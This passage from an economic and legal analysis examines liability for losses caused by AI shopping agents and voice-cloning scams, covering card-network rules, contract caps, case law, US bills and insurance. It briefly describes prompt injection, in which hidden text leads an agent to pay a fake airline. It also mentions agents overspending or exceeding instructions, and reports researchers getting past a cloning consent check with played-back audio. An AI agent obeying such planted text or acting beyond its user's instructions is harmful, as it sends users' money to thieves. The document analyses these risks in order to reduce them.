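About 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. The tasks were designed to be difficult, and a model could fail for not asking enough questions even if the product it bought happened to be suitable, so the 23% figure isn't an estimate of how many real purchases would be wrong. The benchmark also didn't test checkout or payment, where other things can go wrong. Visa sells services meant to make shopping by AI agents more reliable, so it benefits from attention to the problem.

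American Express's cover works less well for the misunderstandings in Visa's test than for clear mistakes, such as exceeding a spending limit, which software can often block anyway. A customer who never mentioned that she needed a certain video format can't easily show that the television differs from her recorded instructions.

Visa's results also don't measure prompt injection. Even a good test of that would show only how often attacks succeed, while the share of purchases that go wrong also depends on how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose hidden text fools an agent one time in 20, and one purchase in 1,000 encounters such text. Thieves would then get the money from one purchase in 20,000, an average loss of about 2 cents on a $390 ticket. A network could afford to cover that. But thieves would plant more hidden text if the first attempts paid well, so the average loss could rise.

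### Payments with no chargeback

AP2 works with any payment method, so a stablecoin payment can have the same records as a card payment. The customer can still be left without a refund. If the agent sends $390 in stablecoins to the fake airline, she may be able to prove what she authorised, what the seller promised and when the money left. But there is no issuer to credit her account and no acquirer that has agreed to return the money.

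An acquirer also has good reason to check a merchant's identity before any sale, since it may have to cover the merchant's chargebacks. Anyone with a wallet can receive stablecoins directly, with no firm required to check who they are. The issuer may be able to freeze the coins, but a thief can often exchange them first.

Honest merchants have reasons to prefer these payments. Merchants avoid card fees, and a customer can't keep the goods and get her money back by falsely claiming that her agent "went rogue". But card fees help pay for cardholders' protections, as the Consumer Bankers Association explains, so a cheaper system may not offer the same protections.

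A stablecoin service could offer some of the same protection. It might hold the traveller's $390 until the airline confirms a valid booking, or fund refunds from a small fee. Either would reduce the cost savings that made the payment attractive, and someone would still have to decide disputes.

### What these rules encourage

The networks' approach gives developers a strong reason to register their agents. A registered agent can get tokens, its purchases are less likely to be blocked, and American Express may one day cover losses from its mistakes. The network can also withdraw the registration of an agent that causes too many disputes. Suresh proposes scoring each agent by its returns and chargebacks across many shops, which would let merchants treat agents with poor records differently.

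Registration will suit large companies better than a programmer whose agent runs on a laptop. Small shops could similarly have trouble getting approved to take payments from agents. According to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers using their Visas*, Visa said in June that ChatGPT could use customers' cards only at approved retailers, with spending limits and mandatory approval.

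Some issuers are already refusing agents that don't use the new systems. JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases when a customer has simply given the agent her card number, while agents are using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). An issuer can have good financial reasons for caution. If it earns $6 on a $390 purchase and bears the whole loss when one goes wrong, it loses money once more than one purchase in 65 fails. (The $6 is only an illustration.)

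Davis Wright Tremaine predicted in 2025 that merchants would block AI agents until they had an accepted way to prove authorisation. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that some retailers and service providers now ban agents. Liability may be only part of the reason, because shops also lose the chance to show adverts and special offers when software does the browsing.

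Private rules can adapt faster than legislation, but the firms with the most bargaining power have the most influence over them. PYMNTS reports that Stripe completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, and merchants complain that it is classed as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. A large airline may be able to negotiate these costs, but a small shop usually has to accept the card or lose the sale.

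The rules published so far favour AI companies. The first version of AP2, a protocol from a company that itself builds AI agents, proposed that the user, merchant or issuer should be responsible in "the vast majority of cases". It made an exception for serious failures by the agent, such as a takeover by a thief, and left each network to set its own liability rules. Under OpenAI's wallet, the shop remains responsible for delivery, returns and customer service. None of the networks' published promises requires the developer to pay for an agent's mistake, though private contracts may. According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

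Visa's benchmark suggests why the developer's share of losses matters. The five models that uncovered the most about the customer's needs passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the least. Asking more questions probably explains some of the difference, but the better models may also be better in other ways. Suppose an extra question costs the developer 5 cents in computing and lost sales, and prevents $1 of expected losses from bad purchases. The developer has a direct financial reason to have its agent ask the question only if it bears more than 5% of those losses. If it bears none, the question is worthwhile only for the sake of its reputation.

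## What developers and deployers can be made to pay

Companies that make or run AI tools seldom have to cover the loss when a tool helps send money to the wrong person. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200,000 a year and prevents $1 million a year in wrong payments. The safeguard prevents more loss than it costs, but under the incentive condition, a developer that thinks only about liability will buy it only if the developer would otherwise bear more than 20% of those losses. That share includes only what the developer would actually pay.

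### Makers of voice-cloning tools

In March 2025 the American consumer group Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of them took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the researchers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice (IT Brew, 2025). Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got past that by playing audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. These products may have improved since, but ElevenLabs is the service that Barrington and colleagues used to make their convincing clones.

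If the woman in Leeds sued the maker of the tool that copied her son's voice, she would probably have to rely on negligence, the general law of carelessness. She would need to prove four things.

1. The company owed her a duty of care. Courts rarely hold one party responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime.
2. It failed to take reasonable care. A tick box looks weak when a competitor asks for a recorded statement.
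3. Its carelessness caused her loss. She has to show that the scammer used this tool and would have failed without it.
4. The law compensates this kind of loss. English and American courts generally don't compensate a purely financial loss, meaning one without injury or damaged property, unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the victim.

She has never dealt with the company, so she would probably lose on the first point, and the fourth would be nearly as hard to win. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI, and that seems right for cloned voices.

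The third point is hard because even a recording of the call may not show which product made the voice. Voice-cloning companies could add a hidden watermark to their audio and collect users' card details, two of the safeguards discussed in JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds*.

But liability can discourage a company from making its clones traceable. Suppose scams using its product cause $1 million of losses, all preventable by the $200,000 safeguard, and the company must pay whenever a victim can identify the product. If victims can do that for 10% of the losses, the company pays $100,000 and skips the safeguard. A watermark that raised the share to 50% would raise its liability to $500,000, so it would buy the safeguard for $200,000 instead. The company therefore saves $100,000 by leaving the watermark out. Lawmakers would have to require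 watermarks separately, as the EU's AI Act does for synthetic audio, though a watermark may not survive a phone line.

Courts have occasionally let victims recover losses without identifying which company made the product that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken claim from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That worked because the manufacturers sold essentially the same drug. Under the same rule, a voice-cloning company with 30% of the market and excellent safeguards would have to pay for 30% of the losses, even if scammers avoided its product.

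Scammers can also download a free voice model and run it on their own computers. The test's author accepted that open-source software complicates matters, Claburn reported in The Register. The $200,000 safeguard is still worthwhile if fewer than 80% of the losses it blocks would happen anyway through another tool, but that share is hard to estimate. Players in Müller and Choong's game found fakes from commercial services harder to catch than fakes in general, so pushing scammers towards free tools might make their clones easier to notice.

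The companies' other reply is that most uses are lawful, such as narrating audiobooks or correcting a recording without going back to the studio. This is a good argument against banning the tools but a weaker one against checking consent, because an honest narrator can read out a sentence to confirm consent. But the check would stop someone who wants to recreate a dead parent's voice.

### The FTC's proposal and shared liability

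In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed a rule that would have barred companies from providing a product they knew, or had reason to know, customers would use for an impersonation scheme. The FTC can seek refunds for consumers from companies that break its rules, so victims might have got some money back, although they couldn't have sued under the rule themselves.

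Technology groups objected to the FTC's proposed rule against supplying the means of deception. According to the Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association asked whether companies would have to police misuse and whether the rule would discourage useful products. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the words "reason to know". The FTC had argued that the provision changed nothing because the practice was already illegal. In December 2024 it dropped the provision "at this time" and continued with a ban on impersonating individuals, which Andreessen Horowitz supported.

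Consumer Reports (2025) petitioned the FTC to hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud, but in December 2025 the agency cancelled a ban on an AI tool for writing reviews. It had barred a company called Rytr from offering the tool, alleging that the tool's likely only use was to produce fake reviews, as Hogan Lovells explains. In cancelling the ban, the FTC said the law doesn't allow it to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Voice cloning has many more lawful uses than Rytr's tool, so the FTC seems unlikely to act against a cloning company unless it can show that the company knew about particular scams.

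In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico propose that the creator of a deepfake, the software's developer, online platforms and financial firms share liability. They also want developers and platforms to obtain a licence before releasing their software. They point out that pursuing only the creators doesn't work well, because they are often anonymous and investigations are slow and expensive.

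Making the developer share the losses makes sense, because no bank can add a consent check to a cloning tool. But suppose the developer, a platform and two banks each bear a quarter of the losses, and that share is just enough to make the developer buy a $200,000 safeguard. If victims can identify the tool behind only half the losses, the developer bears 12.5% and doesn't buy it. Licensing avoids this problem, since a regulator can test the product before anyone loses money, but it can't do much about a free model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

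### What users of AI agents agree to

The user of an AI agent, by contrast, usually has a contract with the company that runs it, and that contract may limit what she can recover. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American consumers capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid over the previous 12 months. They also sent most disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and barred class actions.

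Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an agent, and hidden text makes it send $1,900 to a fake airline. Under a cap like that, she could recover at most $240. If this happened to 1,000 users and all of them won their claims, the company would pay $240,000 of the $1.9 million they lost, or about 13%. That is still too little to make it buy a safeguard like the one above. Many users wouldn't bother with an arbitration over $240, so the real share would be lower.

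A company that charges $20 a month can reasonably say that it isn't insuring everything its customers might buy. But it could limit that risk by capping how much the agent can spend without approval, which would also protect the user.

Consumers in the UK have more protection. A company can't exclude its duty to provide services to them with reasonable care, and any cap on its liability has to be fair. A court might well refuse to enforce a £200 cap against a user whose agent ignored a clear spending limit. EU law also prevents companies from relying on unfair terms against consumers.

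### Vicarious liability and product liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This doesn't fit AI agents well, because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of one. It could also make users liable, because if an agent resembles an employee, the person giving it orders may look like the employer.

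A court can reach a similar result by treating the software's words as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for carelessly misinforming him. The loss was purely financial, but the customer had dealt directly with the airline and relied on what it told him. The user of a shopping agent could make a similar argument against its deployer if the agent told her that a fake airline was genuine.

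Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, in some cases even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts have begun to apply it to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, and ruled that the app could count as a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A user whose agent paid a thief would still have a problem, because product liability usually excludes purely financial losses, and a wrong payment causes no injury or property damage.

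The EU's new Product Liability Directive has the same limit, since its preamble specifically excludes purely financial loss. The directive treats software as a product and applies to new products from 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A mother who lost €5,000 to a cloned voice couldn't claim for the money. If she became clinically depressed as a result, she could in principle claim for the depression, though she would struggle to prove that a defect caused it.

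A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. The proposal covered any type of loss that national law already compensated, which in some countries includes purely financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims therefore have to rely on national law, which is generally more open to claims for financial loss in France than in Germany.

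### Bills in the US Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable under current law. If so, lawsuits won't work in those cases unless Congress changes who can be held liable.

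The most useful bill for victims of payment fraud is probably the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced. It would let people sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so it would remove the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses.

An American mother who lost money to a cloned voice could argue that the cloning tool was dangerous because scams are a foreseeable misuse. To show a defective design, she would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, and a competitor's consent check might be enough. She would also have to show which tool the scammer used. The traveller in Chicago whose agent paid a fake airline would know which product she had used, and could argue that the developer should have made the agent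 ask before paying a new company. The bill would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so a $240 cap might not hold.

A deployer would usually be liable only if it substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay instead. A start-up that builds a shopping agent on a free model from an unreachable foreign developer could therefore be liable for the developer's mistakes as well as its own. This risk would give deployers a reason to choose suppliers carefully, but it would also favour large developers that can pay damages.

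The bill may not help banks. Its list of who can sue covers attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals, although the bill refers elsewhere to harm to businesses. A bank that had refunded the traveller might have to take over her claim instead of bringing its own.

Three newer proposals concentrate on harm to third parties or hacking.

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
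- A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it).
- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

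Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of three current bills on frontier AI, but it may do little about wrong payments. Its liability rule fits an agent that breaks into someone else's bank account without instructions to do so. The rule may not cover a voice clone, because the clone does what the scammer intends. It also may not cover an agent that overspends, because the agent harms its own user, who may not count as a third party. The sponsors are still consulting on the text, so this could change. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

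None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Some lawmakers want to protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would shield them from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their tools, unless the developer acted recklessly or deliberately did wrong, according to NBC News.

### The Binance theft

A deployer that holds its customers' money can face a huge loss even without a special AI law. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used fake job interviews and one of the company's internal AI tools, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. Binance said it would absorb the entire loss with reserve funds (Altus (2026), in *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist*).

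Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that Binance has since reimbursed its users, but that its emergency fund holds only about $500 million. That is about 8% of what the thieves took. A smaller exchange with the same weakness would probably have gone bankrupt, leaving its customers with most of the loss.

Binance also risked losing business. Customers withdrew a net $3.6 billion of cryptoassets after it restored withdrawals, though Claims Journal's *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft* (2026) describes this as a relatively soft blow. The company therefore had ample financial reason to secure the tool, but it still failed to. Liability can make a precaution worthwhile, but a company won't take that precaution unless it notices the danger.

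If the tool relied on another company's model, Binance could try to recover some of the money from that company. Binance would have to show that a fault in the model caused the theft, rather than the fake interviews or the access it had given the tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, a claim against the model's developer would be difficult.

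### Four ways to make AI companies pay

Lawmakers could make a developer pay for its agents' wrong payments in several ways. Suppose the agents make $1.25 million of wrong payments a year, and a $200,000 safeguard would prevent $1 million of them. Suppose also that users who sue the developer directly recover 10% of their losses, while banks that refund users and then seek the money from the developer recover 50% of what they refunded.

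| Rule | What the developer saves by buying the safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Users sue the developer | $100,000 in compensation | No |
| Banks refund users and recover half | $500,000 in compensation | Yes |
| The same, with compulsory insurance | Up to $500,000 in premiums | Yes, if the insurer checks for the safeguard |
| The same, with a safe harbour for developers that have the safeguard | $625,000 in compensation | Yes |

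Banks could recover more than users because they can combine many small claims and spot a pattern. A bank can see that the same agent has paid the same fake airline 300 times, even if each traveller thinks she was just unlucky. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many customers to go to their banks anyway when an agent makes a mistake. British law already gives banks this kind of recourse against licensed payment initiation providers. The banks would still bear half the loss in the example, so they would have a reason to stop suspicious payments. But they would need access to the agent's logs, and refunding everyone would attract some false claims.

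Compulsory insurance helps when the developer doesn't have enough money to pay damages, as with a start-up that has only $150,000. If the start-up must buy insurance to operate, installing the safeguard could lower its premium by up to $500,000, provided that the insurer checks that the safeguard is in place.

Insurers have only recently begun to deal with this risk. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, so a company's ordinary liability insurance might not cover its agent. Insurers also have reason to worry that one piece of hidden text could fool thousands of agents built on the same model in a single day. Car insurers can predict their costs much better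 because crashes rarely happen all at once.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. It gives the developer a stronger reason to buy the safeguard, because buying it also frees the developer from paying for the remaining $250,000 of losses. The developer would buy it if it otherwise had to cover more than 16% of all wrong payments, compared with 20% without the safe harbour. But liability would then give it no reason to do more, even if spending another $20,000 would prevent $100,000 of the remaining losses. The AI LEAD Act has no such safe harbour. A court could consider a developer's compliance with safety rules but still find its product defective.

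Standards work better for simple safeguards, such as a spending limit enforced outside the AI model, than for resistance to prompt injection, where attackers keep changing their methods. Safe harbours also have no effect if developers have little liability to avoid. If users recover only 10% of $1.25 million in losses, the developer pays $125,000 and has no reason to spend $200,000 on protection.

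### Small and open-source developers

A safeguard may cost a small developer as much as a large one. If a start-up has a tenth as many users, the same $200,000 safeguard would prevent only $100,000 of wrong payments, so a standard that required it would waste money. Ordinary liability works better here because the start-up pays for the losses it causes and can choose a cheaper precaution, such as asking the user to approve every payment.

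The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published two model bills for US states in July 2026 that try to protect smaller companies. Its strict liability bill would apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train or control the most powerful models, and would exempt start-ups and university researchers (Future of Life Institute (2026)). But it covers only catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent sent $1,900 to a thief. The more relevant bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act*, would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer and void contracts that pass the developer's liability on to other businesses (Future of Life Institute (2026)). A start-up that built an agent on a large company's model then couldn't be required by contract to cover that company's share of a claim.

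Open-source developers are harder to fit into these rules. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer has no exception for volunteers, so it could cover a programmer who publishes a voice model for free. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. The same distinction makes sense for payment losses, because a company selling an agent can add spending limits, keep logs and buy insurance, while a volunteer has no control over what people do with a model after they download it.
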